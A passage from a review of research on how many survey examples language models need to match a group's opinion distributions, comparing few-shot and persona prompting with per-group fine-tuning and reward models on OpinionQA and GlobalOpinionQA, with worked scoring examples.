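# How many examples a language model needs to match a new group's opinions: prompting compared with training

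## The question, the survey data and the measure of alignment

Large language models answer questions of opinion, and their answers are closer to some people's views than to others'. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) put survey questions to a model from the AI company Anthropic in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. The model's answers were most similar to those of respondents in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Anyone who wants the model to reflect a different population has to adapt it. One way is to put information about that population in the prompt, the text the model receives. Another is further training, which changes the model's weights (its internal parameters) or adds a second network beside it. Both methods can use the population's recorded answers, but they need different numbers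 of them.

Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, tested how well Llama 2, an openly released model with 13 billion parameters, could predict Nigerians' answers to survey questions. They gave the model the results of some questions, for example ten, including the wording, the answer options and the share of respondents who chose each option. The model then had to predict the shares for other questions in the survey. They tracked how the quality of the predictions changed as they supplied more Nigerian results.

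A group here is any set of people whose answers a researcher pools, such as a country, a demographic group or a party's voters. A user is a group of one person. A group's opinion distribution on a question is the share of the group that chooses each option. Each of the ten Nigerian results is a context example, meaning a recorded preference of the group that a method receives so that it can adapt. Held-out questions are those whose results the method does not receive, and only these count towards its score.

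### Ways of adapting a model

Six methods recur in the research.

- Persona prompting names or describes the group in the prompt ("How would someone from Nigeria respond to this question?") and supplies none of its answers.
- Few-shot prompting places the context examples in the prompt of an unchanged model and then poses the new question.
- Per-group supervised fine-tuning updates the model's weights on one group's examples, which yields one adapted model per group.
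- A per-group reward model learns from one group's examples to score how much that group favours an answer.
- In-context fine-tuning trains a language model on many groups to predict answers from context examples in its prompt, then gives it a new group's examples without further training.
- A preference module is a small separate network that learns, across many groups, to predict a group's preferences from its context examples. Group Preference Optimization (GPO), the method Zhao and colleagues propose, is the main case.

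In-context fine-tuning and preference modules both depend on meta-training, which is training on many groups so that a method can adapt to an unseen group from a few examples. Both methods have therefore been trained on other countries' survey answers before they are given the ten Nigerian results.

Persona prompting takes very little effort, but its predictions can be badly wrong. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults, it assigned a 73.9% probability to "morally unacceptable", which about 31% of Russian respondents had chosen. Context examples give a method some evidence for correcting such errors.

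Few-shot prompting is the natural baseline for the training methods because it uses the same examples without changing the model. A method's crossing point is the smallest number of context examples at which it scores higher than few-shot prompting with the same examples. A plateau is a range over which more examples do not noticeably raise the score. A method that improves slowly can still overtake prompting if prompting plateaus early, at a score the slower method eventually passes.

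### Two survey datasets

Most of the evidence on US groups comes from OpinionQA, a dataset built from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduces the dataset. Pew's American Trends Panel has about 10,000 members, many of whom answer repeatedly, and each poll drew between roughly 2,500 and 10,200 responses. OpinionQA holds 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as guns, privacy, race and family life, with opinion distributions for 60 demographic groups. Santurkar and colleagues calculate each distribution by adding up the choices of a group's members using Pew's survey weights, which correct for sampling bias and non-response.

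The adaptation studies mostly use a smaller subset of the survey data. To test whether prompts could steer a model, Santurkar and colleagues picked 500 questions on which groups frequently disagree and 22 groups, and Zhao and colleagues used the same selections. The 22 groups are two regions (Northeast and South), two levels of education, men and women, three political ideologies, two income bands, the two main parties, four racial or ethnic groups and five religious categories, including atheists. Contested questions make the test more informative because a method could do well on questions where all groups agree by predicting the national average. However, the groups overlap. One respondent may count as a woman, a Southerner, a Protestant and a Republican, so if a method is trained on conservatives and then tested on Republicans as a "new" group, its training data already includes many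 of the same people.

GlobalOpinionQA, the dataset of Durmus and colleagues, serves the same purpose for countries. It combines 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys with 353 from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, for 2,556 in all. A country's opinion distribution gives, for each option, the number of respondents who chose it divided by the number who answered the question. Zhao and colleagues report 2,554 questions and use 14 of the 138 countries: Nigeria, Egypt, India, China, Japan, Germany, France, Spain, the United States, Canada, Brazil, Argentina, Australia and New Zealand.

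A country's distribution averages over people who disagree, and Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that this hides the variety within the country. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a review of the field, shows how much it can hide with a constructed example. In one half of a population 80% favour option A, in the other half 20% do, and a model predicts the two rates the wrong way round. Its prediction for the whole population, 50%, is exactly right, but its prediction for each half is off by 60 percentage points. A good score for Nigeria therefore doesn't show how well the model does for young Nigerians or for Nigerian Muslims.

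The "true" distributions are themselves estimates. The World Values Survey requires at least 1,200 adults per country. In a simple random sample of that size, a share of 40% has a margin of error of almost 3 percentage points. For a subgroup of 100 respondents, the margin would be nearly 10 points. Wu and Bodhwani argue that evaluations should account for this uncertainty in their results instead of treating every survey percentage as exact.

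### Scoring a prediction

The alignment score is one minus a normalised distance between the predicted and the true distribution, averaged over the held-out questions. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The distance measure depends on whether the answer options are ordered.

For OpinionQA, where options typically run along a scale such as "A great deal" to "Not at all", Santurkar and colleagues chose the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work means the amount of probability moved times the number of steps it moves along the scale. With P for the group's distribution, P̂ for the prediction and N for the number of options:

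Alignment score = average over questions of [ 1 − W(P, P̂) / (N − 1) ]

The divisor N − 1 is the largest possible distance, which occurs when the two distributions have all their probability at opposite ends of the scale. Santurkar and colleagues leave the "Refused" option out of the calculation because it has no place on the scale. They place a hedging answer, such as "Neither good nor bad", at the average position of the other options.

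They argue that the measure should take the order of the answer options into account. Suppose everyone in a group answers "A great deal". One model puts all its probability on "A fair amount", the next option down, and another puts it all on "Not at all". Under a distance measure that ignores order, the two models are equally wrong.

Suppose a group answers a four-option question with shares of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and a model with no information about the group predicts 0.25 for each option. Turning the prediction into the group's actual shares requires moving 0.15 of probability three steps, from the fourth option to the first, and 0.05 one step, from the third to the second. The work is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50. Dividing this by 3, the largest possible distance on four options, gives 0.167, so the alignment score is 1 − 0.167 = 0.833.

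For GlobalOpinionQA the score uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares the distributions option by option. Let M be the average of P and P̂. Then:

JS distance = square root of [ ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ P̂ log(P̂/M) ]

Alignment score = average over questions of [ 1 − JS distance ]

Zhao and colleagues justify the switch by saying that these questions generally lack ordered options and that the dataset supplies no ordinal scores. Some questions do lack an order, such as one that asks which of seven countries the respondent would trust most to stop killings abroad, with "none of these" as an eighth option. But many of the examples that Durmus and colleagues print have clearly ordered options, running from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly" or from "Very satisfied" to "Not at all satisfied". On those questions the Jensen-Shannon score ignores the order, so it penalizes a small error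 on the scale as much as a large one.

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) uses a third measure, total variation distance. The study draws questions from both datasets and adds its own set on interest in books. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. This equals the share of probability that would have to move for the distributions to match, regardless of how far it moves, so lower is better. In the worked example it is ½ × (0.15 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.15) = 0.20.

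The table below gives all three measures for four possible predictions about the same group, whose true shares are 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The Jensen-Shannon column uses base-2 logarithms.

| Prediction | Score from Wasserstein distance | Score from Jensen-Shannon distance | Total variation distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 (close) | 0.950 | 0.930 | 0.05 |
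| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 (uninformed) | 0.833 | 0.799 | 0.20 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 (reversed) | 0.667 | 0.608 | 0.40 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 (everything on the top answer) | 0.667 | 0.371 | 0.60 |

The reversed prediction and the one that puts all its probability on the most popular answer score the same under the Wasserstein distance but very differently under the Jensen-Shannon distance. No conversion factor can turn one measure's scores into the other's, so 0.80 on OpinionQA and 0.80 on GlobalOpinionQA do not describe equally good predictions. The Jensen-Shannon score also depends on the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, the uninformed guess would get 0.833 instead of 0.799, and a prediction with no overlap would get 0.167 instead of 0. Wu and Bodhwani ask authors to state the base and whether they report the distance or its square, the divergence. A crossing point is easier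 to compare across datasets than a score, because it is a number of examples and compares two methods on the same scale, although a change of measure could still shift it.

The second row of the table matters most for interpreting the results. A guess that uses no knowledge of the group scores 0.833, so a method can improve on it by at most 0.167. A gain of 0.05 is therefore 30% of the possible improvement, although it is only 5% of the full scale from 0 to 1. In Santurkar and colleagues' results, scores without steering also fell in a narrow range, from about 0.66 to 0.84 across nine models and 60 groups.

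The uniform guess's score also depends on the questions. If everyone in a group picks the first of four ordered options, the uniform guess scores only 0.5, and if the group splits evenly, it scores 1. The baseline therefore has to be calculated on the same questions as the methods being tested. Zhao and colleagues include a uniform guess among their comparisons. A language model can do worse than this baseline. In tests by Meister and colleagues, the uniform guess had an average total variation distance of 0.363, while OpenAI's GPT-4 had a worse average of 0.550 when the readout (the method for getting a distribution from a model) used the probabilities it gave to each option's letter.

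### Predicting a group and pleasing its members

A high alignment score means that a method accurately predicts how a group's answers divide. It does not measure whether members of the group would like a given reply. For example, Durmus and colleagues' data include a question on whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, and 48.67% of respondents in Turkey chose the economy. A model that predicts exactly that figure matches the group perfectly but still has no basis for deciding which view a particular Turkish user holds, or what an essay on the subject should say to satisfy that user.

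Wu and Bodhwani's review makes the same distinction, separating matching a population's response frequencies from following a stated perspective, and both from personalisation, which concerns what suits one individual. Success at one does not show success at another. The evidence also differs, because survey shares record how people answer a fixed question, while ratings of a chatbot's replies depend on which replies the raters saw and cannot show a preference for a viewpoint that was missing from them. For a single user, the opinion distribution is just the option they chose, so in their tests on individuals Zhao and colleagues count how often the option with the highest predicted preference is the one the person picked, instead of using the alignment score.

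Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether a model that matches a group's opinions on multiple-choice questions also matches them in free conversation. They present OpinionQA as a probe of model behaviour and "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized", partly because a model that faithfully reproduces a group's opinions will also reproduce the group's prejudices.

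## The case for prompting an unchanged model

A researcher who wants predictions for Nigeria can write a prompt and get them within seconds, then change the country's name to get predictions for Egypt. Prompting requires no training run and no adapted copy of the model for each group, and the researcher can add new survey results to the prompt on the day they come out. It also works with models that companies offer only as a paid service, without releasing the weights. The same prompt still works when the researcher switches to a better model, whereas adapted weights fit only the model they came from.

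Models also learn from text in which many groups state and argue over their opinions, so a model may have most of the information it needs about Nigerian opinion before it sees any survey results. A handful of examples might then be enough for the model to use that knowledge, and prompting should improve as models learn more. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models predict group-level behaviour, gives this some support. Performance on it correlated strongly (0.939) with scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. However, the models struggled most with religious and ideological groups, and the OpinionQA subset contains several of those.

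### Building the prompt

In their benchmark, Meister and colleagues use a persona prompt to have the model simulate an answer from a group, such as "a group of Democrats". Their few-shot prompt also names the group and adds five questions with the group's actual answer percentages.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, reuse this structure and print the wording. The few-shot prompt begins with an instruction to estimate the distribution of a group's responses to a new question, given the distributions for related questions. Up to five of these related questions follow, each with lettered answer options and the percentage of the group that chose each one. After a reminder that the group stays the same, the prompt ends with the new question and its options, without percentages. The persona prompt also contains five worked examples, but they come from a random group, and the model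 is instructed to use them only as a guide to the format. Only the few-shot prompt therefore contains data about the target group.

The instructions that Meister and colleagues gave to human participants include an example of how a group's answers to other questions can help predict its answer to a new one. The group is Americans aged 18 to 29, and the new question is whether widespread use of driverless vehicles would decrease or increase the number of people killed or injured in traffic. The context examples show that 69% of the group had heard a lot about efforts to develop these vehicles, 65% thought that much less traffic in major cities was likely, and 78% thought that many professional drivers would lose their jobs. These answers describe a group that has heard of the technology and expects both benefits and drawbacks, although they don't answer the question about accidents.

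The researchers chose examples by comparing the questions' text embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, and finding the ten questions most similar to each new one. Because Pew often asks nearly identical questions, the researchers kept only the five of those ten with the most distinct answer distributions, to stop the model from copying one. This selection needs a large stock of answered questions. For GlobalOpinionQA, they kept only countries with at least 600 other responses, which reduced the number of countries from 138 to 19. Someone who has just five answers from a group has to use those five, whether or not they are relevant to the new question.

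### Getting a distribution out of the model

Meister and colleagues tested three ways to get answer percentages from a model. The first uses token probabilities, meaning how likely the model is to produce each option's letter as its next token (a word or part of a word). In the second, the model writes 30 simulated answers as a string of letters, such as "ABBBAABD...", and the researcher counts the letters. In the third, the researcher asks the model to write out the percentages.

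A biased-coin test shows why the choice of output format matters. The prompt gives the chance of heads and instructs the model to simulate a flip. If the stated chance is 70%, the token for heads should have a probability of 0.7. The test requires no knowledge of public opinion, because the correct distribution is in the prompt. Even so, the token probabilities were far from the stated values, while the 30-flip sequences and the written percentages came much closer.

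The same thing happened with survey questions. With token probabilities, GPT-4's average total variation distance was 0.550, worse than the uniform guess's 0.363. It fell to 0.278 with the 30-answer sequence and to 0.229 with written percentages. The questions and the information about the groups were identical, so the differences came from the readout alone. Token probabilities did worse partly because they concentrate on one or two options, even where a group's real answers are spread out.

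These models are thus better at describing a distribution than at sampling from it. Meister and colleagues call the difference the knowledge-to-simulation gap, and they measure it as the percentage increase in distance from the true distribution when the model writes 30 answers instead of giving percentages. The gap ranged from 9% for GPT-3.5 to 44% for Anthropic's Opus. Some of it is due to chance, because even 30 perfect draws from the true distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average. A researcher who needs simulated respondents can avoid the problem by asking the model for percentages and using ordinary software to draw answers from them.

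Temperature scaling, which flattens the token probabilities mathematically, cut GPT-4's distance to 0.273 but barely helped Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, whose distance fell from 0.495 to 0.469. The researchers chose the amount of flattening using the true answers, so these figures overstate how well the technique works without them. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), which covers 15 models and three readouts, reports that between one and ten true answers can be enough to calibrate a model's output distributions. A few known answers may therefore help correct the output as well as fill the prompt.

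The measured number of examples at which training overtakes few-shot prompting depends on the method used to read the prompted model's answers. This is also true of the 2023 experiments. A poor method lowers the prompted score, which makes prompting easier to beat.

### What five examples added

The main experiment covered five models from 2023 and 2024 and three datasets. Meister and colleagues drew 100 contested questions from OpinionQA, along with six groups: Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black Americans and White Americans. They also took the 100 GlobalOpinionQA questions on which countries disagreed most. For the third dataset, 346 people rated on a four-point scale how likely they were to read books from a *New York Times* list of 235, and the researchers grouped the respondents by party and sex.

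The table gives the total variation distance for written percentages, where lower is better. Much newer models have replaced all five of these, so the differences between the two kinds of prompt are more informative than the scores.

| Model | OpinionQA: persona | OpinionQA: few-shot | Countries: persona | Countries: few-shot | Books: persona | Books: few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.181 | 0.179 | 0.319 | 0.237 | 0.248 | 0.208 |
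| Anthropic Opus | 0.238 | 0.146 | 0.275 | 0.208 | 0.285 | 0.207 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.226 | 0.211 | 0.327 | 0.234 | 0.257 | 0.208 |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.252 | 0.297 | 0.221 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.292 | 0.280 | 0.397 | 0.314 | 0.239 | 0.226 |
| Uniform guess | 0.381 | 0.381 | 0.486 | 0.486 | 0.223 | 0.223 |

Few-shot prompting scored better in all 15 comparisons. The researchers' summary makes an exception of GPT-3.5, but that exception applies to the 30-answer readout, where GPT-3.5's distance on OpinionQA rose from 0.317 to 0.339 when it received examples. They tested few-shot prompting only with five examples, so the experiment can't show how much further it improves with more examples before it levels off.

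Five examples reduced the distance by an average of about 0.03 for the US groups and 0.08 for the countries. This fits the argument from prior knowledge, since models have probably read more about Democrats and Republicans than about opinion in most countries. The examples hardly helped GPT-4 on OpinionQA, where the group's name alone had already brought the distance to 0.181. They helped Opus a lot on the same questions, so their value depends on the model as well as the group.

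None of the models beat the uniform guess on the book data by more than 0.016, partly because the data are noisy. Each group supplied only about 18 ratings per book, so even a perfect forecaster would miss the recorded shares by roughly 0.16 if the group's opinions were evenly spread.

Crowd workers did the OpinionQA and book tasks under the same conditions, and their average distance was 0.250. When the models wrote their estimates as percentages, GPT-4 scored 0.204 on those two datasets, and only GPT-3.5, at 0.259, did worse than the crowd workers. Examples helped the human participants too. Belonging to the group made no statistically significant difference. Democrats, for instance, were not reliably better than Republicans at estimating what Democrats think. Meister and colleagues find the models' lead only slightly encouraging, because people are known to be bad at this task. They argue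 that nobody would base social science on participants' guesses about each other's opinions, and that the models were only slightly better.

### Newer models

Liu and colleagues repeated the test with six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on versions of the same three datasets. With persona prompting, the average distance was 0.288 for written percentages and about 0.507 for token probabilities, so the gap between the two methods has persisted.

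Prompting has not clearly improved with each new model, although SimBench found that more knowledgeable models tend to predict groups better. With persona prompting and written percentages, the five older models average about 0.276, slightly better than the newer six at 0.288. The comparison is rough because the newer study includes more countries and several of its models are mid-sized. GPT-4.1 also did worse than its predecessor, GPT-4o, on all three datasets when predictions were read from token probabilities.

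With token probabilities, five examples did not reliably help either. They made the predictions for US groups worse for all six models, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash's distance rising from 0.335 to 0.429, but improved the book predictions for all six and the country predictions for five. These figures are derived by subtraction from a score reported by Liu and colleagues, which combines how close a distribution is to the group's answers with whether it has the same top answer as the token probabilities. The score can't be separated this way for written percentages, so it doesn't show how much five examples help newer models with the better readout.

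Liu and colleagues also found that, on questions from the World Values Survey, the answer with the highest written percentage differed from the answer with the highest token probability 37% of the time, averaged over three models. They therefore treat written percentages as a measure of the information a model has about a group, and token probabilities as a measure of how it would answer in use. Written percentages are the relevant measure for forecasting a survey, while token probabilities matter more for a chatbot that has to answer as a member of the group.

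Written percentages can also score well just by being close to an even split. On a scale from 0 (all on one option) to 1 (an even split), people's answers to the World Values Survey averaged 0.77, the written percentages 0.83 to 0.87, and the token probabilities 0.17 to 0.51. Mongolia was the second-best match for one model, OLMo-3.1-32B, with an alignment score of 0.888, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text and the prompt named no country. Mongolian opinion on these questions is close to evenly divided, so a uniform guess would have scored 0.863.

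### Stereotypes, and what examples correct

Naming a group may lead a model to produce a caricature of it. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) doubts that persona prompts capture the diversity within a group and suggests they may only activate surface associations with its name.

When Meister and colleagues asked models to answer as Democrats about how likely they were to read a book, the models greatly overstated Democrats' interest. On average, the models assigned 13% of answers to "very unlikely", compared with 33% among actual Democrats, and 25% to "very likely", compared with 12%. People who guessed at Democrats' answers made the same mistake to a smaller degree. Including five true answer distributions in the prompt reduced the models' error considerably.

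On this dataset, all five models did worse with a persona prompt than with no group named. Opus's distance rose from 0.210 to 0.285 with the label, and adding examples brought it back to 0.207, so most of their benefit came from undoing the harm the label had caused. On the political questions in OpinionQA, the label helped a great deal, cutting GPT-4's distance from 0.400 to 0.181. Party names are evidently a reliable guide to opinions on gun laws but a misleading one to reading habits. Examples of a group's true answers help most where the stereotype is wrong, though the evidence that they correct it comes from a single type of question.

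Making the persona more detailed does not have the same effect. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to simulate members of US groups, with 30 personas for each group, and had the model write its answers as percentages. On the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, a prompt with one attribute, such as "You are Male", gave a total variation distance of 0.151. Personas that the model invented did worse, at 0.160, as did personas based on people's shopping or film reviews, at 0.163 and 0.169. Results on four other surveys varied, but the more detailed personas rarely beat the one-attribute prompt.

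Personas built from respondents' own answers to the target survey beat the one-attribute prompt once they drew on at least 40% of the survey's questions and included the respondents' true demographic details. With 80% of the questions, the distance fell from 0.131 to 0.111 in one run, and two repeat runs gave smaller improvements. This method needs far more data than five group percentages, and it requires individual people's records. The results suggest that the improvement comes from the group's real answers, since adding description without them usually didn't help.

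### Prompting with few or no true answers

If examples mainly bring out what a model already knows, the model might be able to supply them itself. Mahbub, Pei and Feng tested this idea in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026). Their method starts with random answers to a list of questions for a country. It then changes the answers step by step, searching for the set in which the model can best predict each answer from all the others. The finished set goes into a prompt as examples. The main version uses no true answers from the group.

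They tested it on 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions with two or three options, for 13 countries, and measured how often the model picked the country's most common answer. Llama 3.1 70B did so 63.9% of the time with only the country named, 71.2% with true examples and 71.7% with the inferred ones. On OpinionQA, where the groups were Democrats, Republicans and independents, it picked the group's most common answer 69.5% of the time with only the group named, 81.0% with true examples and 81.9% with inferred ones.

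The inferred answers matched the survey's majority only 72% to 89% of the time, depending on the country. To find out why they worked, Mahbub and colleagues made a second set with as many errors but answers that were less consistent with each other. With this second set, accuracy on the countries fell by about eight points according to their text, or just under five according to their detailed results. Either drop suggests that examples work partly by indicating a coherent outlook, which the model then applies to new questions.

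This is good evidence that examples draw out existing knowledge, but it only covers majority answers. A method can pick the right majority answer every time and still confuse a 55% majority with a 95% one, which the alignment score would penalize. The method is also less convenient than ordinary prompting, because one search takes four to six hours. On the country questions, the smaller models got only about half to two-thirds of the benefit that true examples give.

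The model's own knowledge was not enough for some countries. Inferred answers did not significantly improve accuracy for Nigeria or Russia, and they reduced it for Brazil. For the three countries with the lowest scores, Mahbub and colleagues added four true answers each, on the questions where the model was least certain, and let the method infer the rest. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than 30 points to 70%. It reached only 42% with true answers to four randomly chosen questions, so the choice of questions mattered a lot. Indonesia and Britain reached 61% and 76%, compared with 54% and 61% with random questions. The other countries showed no significant change.

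*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses no survey answers from the target group, but it does use public statistics on the group's population. For each question, a model chooses which of education, religion and ethnicity are relevant, in addition to age and gender. The method combines these attributes into groups such as older religious women, discards implausible combinations and writes a persona for each remaining group. The model then generates several perspectives for each persona and predicts an answer distribution from each perspective, and the method averages these distributions. It typically uses about 32 groups per country and question.

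The test covered 2,088 GlobalOpinionQA questions and 131 countries. With four open models of at most 14 billion parameters, naming only the country gave an average Jensen-Shannon distance between 0.322 and 0.418. The new method reduced this to between 0.267 and 0.287. On three of the four models, it also did better than fine-tuning on survey distributions from 730 other questions. On the fourth, Mistral-7B, fine-tuning did clearly better, at 0.217 against 0.292.

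Averaging may account for part of the improvement. Wu and colleagues read the predictions from token probabilities, and the average of many concentrated predictions is more spread out than any one of them, which usually brings it closer to real opinion. Averaging is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because results generally got worse when they removed the demographic details and kept the multiple perspectives. They acknowledge that the personas may still reproduce stereotypes, and the prompt contains no true answers to correct them. Their main comparison has no few-shot prompt, so it doesn't show how many true answers would improve predictions as much as the whole procedure does.

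## The case for training on each group's own examples

The argument for training on each group's own examples is that only weight updates let a model keep learning as the group's data grow, while the gains from prompting level off. A model given Nigerian results in a few-shot prompt has to process them again for every new question, and it can use them only as well as its original training allows, no matter how many there are. Training instead stores what the model learns from the results in its weights. A researcher with 1,000 Nigerian results can train on all of them, in several passes, without needing a prompt long enough to hold them.

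### Per-group supervised fine-tuning

In the version that Zhao and colleagues tested, each training step picks one of the questions whose results are known, draws one answer at random in proportion to the group's shares, and adjusts the weights to make that answer more likely. With ψ for the model's weights, q for a training question and r for an answer sampled from the group's distribution on it, the loss that training minimises is:

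Loss = − average over (q, r) of log p_ψ(r | q)

Suppose 40% of a group answer "A great deal" to a question, 30% "A fair amount", 20% "Not much" and 10% "Not at all". Ten draws in exact proportion would give ten training pairs with the same question. The target would be "A great deal" in four of them, "A fair amount" in three, "Not much" in two and "Not at all" in one. Random draws rarely match the proportions exactly, and about 35% of sets of ten would not include "Not at all". More draws reduce this noise but add no information about the group, so even a thousand pairs from one question still count as one context example.

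The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the group's shares. Here, using natural logarithms, the average loss is 1.28 for a model that predicts the shares exactly, 1.39 for a uniform guess, and 1.86 for a model that puts 85% on "A great deal" and 5% on each other option. Training therefore pushes the model's probabilities toward the group's shares, even though each pair contains a single answer.

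This loss uses token probabilities, which Meister and colleagues found unreliable in unadapted models. Any gain from fine-tuning may therefore come partly from making these probabilities more reliable, which would help with any group, and only partly from learning what Nigerians think.

The sampling step is optional. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2025) trains the probabilities of the option labels directly on the observed share of respondents who chose each option. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, so each update uses a whole distribution.

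### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which for Llama 2 13B means 13 billion numbers. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a small correction, called an adapter, to some of the model's weight matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is small; Zhao and colleagues used 12 for all the methods that train the language model. For a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, a common size in Llama 2 13B, B and A together hold 122,880 numbers, about 0.5% of the 26.2 million in the full matrix.

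LoRA can train far fewer weights than full fine-tuning with little loss of accuracy. *Polypersona* (2025), which trains small models to write survey responses, reports that LoRA cut the number of trainable weights by about 98% and kept over 95% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07% once each had a suitable learning rate, but the task was to classify prompts by safety, not to predict opinions.

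### Per-group reward models

Zhao and colleagues build their reward model by adding a small output layer, called a head, to the language model. The head converts the model's internal representation of a question and one possible answer into a single number. Training minimises the squared error between this number, s, and the share of the group that chose the answer:

Loss = average over (q, r) of ( s(q, r) − group's share for r )²

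For a new question, the model scores each option separately, and a softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

Predicted share of r = exp(s(q, r)) / sum of exp(s) over all options

Taken literally, this recipe flattens even perfect predictions toward an even split. Suppose the head predicts the shares in the example exactly, as 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The softmax converts them to 0.29, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.21, which lowers the alignment score from 1 to 0.875, compared with 0.833 for a uniform guess. As long as the scores stay between 0 and 1, as shares do, no option out of four can receive more than 48%. Zhao and colleagues describe no rescaling that would prevent this, so the flattening may have hurt their reward model's results.

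They suggest that the reward model did worse than supervised fine-tuning because it overfitted. An overfitted model reproduces its training examples, including their accidental features, but predicts new ones badly. Both methods had 15 examples with Alpaca 7B, an older open model, and 20 with Llama 2 13B. If each example is a question with four options, 20 examples give 80 answer shares to fit. A linear head on Llama 2 13B has 5,120 weights, enough to match all 80 without finding any pattern that holds for other questions, and the LoRA adapter adds many more. The reward model may have had even less data, because the paper defines an example as a whole question for fine-tuning but as a single question-answer pair for the reward model. On that reading, the reward model's 20 examples would cover only five four-option questions.

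Zhao and colleagues limited overfitting by using a validation score to decide when to stop training. Computing that score requires answered questions that are not used for training, so someone with only 15 results from a group would have to train on fewer than 15.

Fine-tuning also gets more information than the reward model from the same results. It keeps the model's existing output layer, so a few examples only have to adjust probabilities that already reflect some knowledge of opinion, while the reward model's head starts with no such knowledge. In fine-tuning, raising one option's probability also lowers the others. The reward model scores each pair alone, so it has to learn from the examples that shares average 50% on two-option questions and 20% on five-option ones. The reward model has the advantage of training on exact shares, while fine-tuning relies on random draws, but with 15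 or 20 examples this did not make up for its disadvantages.

### Prompting and fine-tuning on survey answers

Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, used both prompting and training to predict individual Americans' answers from their age, education, income and other characteristics. They tested 37 opinion questions from the 2022 General Social Survey and 46 health questions from the 2017 National Health Interview Survey. The few-shot prompts contained 20 examples per question for the first survey and 15 for the second. Each example was one earlier respondent's profile and answer, so it held far less information than a group's full distribution of answers.

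For fine-tuning, they trained a single adapter for Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on earlier waves of both surveys, rather than one for each group or survey. They note that they didn't compare pooled with survey-specific training. They don't report the number of training pairs. The earlier waves contain 46,971 observations for the General Social Survey and about 6.14 million for the health survey, but fine-tuning used only a subset of respondents from 2000 onward.

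Wei and Zhu judged predictions by how much they sharpened a real survey's estimates. If predictions explain a fraction R² of the variation in answers, combining them with a survey of n people can give the precision of a survey of n / (1 − R²) people. The best language models were prompted ones. GPT-5-mini added the equivalent of 2.6% more respondents to the health survey, and GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning added 2.8% to the opinion survey. This doesn't show that prompting is better than fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model was a different and probably weaker one. Conventional statistical models trained on the earlier waves did much better than any language model, adding 12.2% and 7.5% respectively.

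One of their experiments varied the amount of training data. For self-rated health, the correlation between a conventional model's predictions and people's answers was about 0.33 with 100 training observations, 0.46 with 1,000 and 0.49 with 5,000. GPT-5-mini reached 0.443 without training on the question. The conventional model therefore overtook GPT-5-mini somewhere below 1,000 observations and kept improving, although the last 4,000 added only 0.03. This is not strictly the point where training a language model overtakes prompting it, because the trained model was not a language model and GPT-5-mini received no additional examples. The results do fit the claim that training needs more examples before it helps, but keeps improving over a larger number of them.

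Fine-tuning shows larger gains in comparisons within the same language model, but the baseline in these comparisons is a prompt without examples. In *AlignSurvey* (2025), training on survey data raised the accuracy of three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by about 10 to 15 percentage points and roughly halved their Wasserstein distance.

Huang and colleagues show that such gains depend on whether the model has trained on the same questions. They trained three models on small samples from five surveys in Europe, China and worldwide, then tested how well the models predicted the full surveys' distributions on the same questions. Fine-tuning cut the Wasserstein distance by at least 85% compared with plain prompting. But the samples were already close to the full surveys, with an average distance of 0.135. The fine-tuned models averaged 0.119 to 0.139, so one of them was slightly worse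 than the data it had trained on. Fine-tuning reduced the distance by 22% to 32% in a separate test with new questions, new populations or both, which is closer to the task of predicting a group's other answers.

Studies of other tasks give very different estimates of how many examples training needs. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation* (2025) found that 16 examples were too few for a rank-4 adapter to learn to label parts of speech, while 64 or more helped substantially. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit advertising, few-shot prompting performed nearly as well as an adapter trained on 4,480 labelled examples. Neither result transfers directly to opinions, but both suggest that 15 or 20 examples are few for training.

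### Reward models for seven countries

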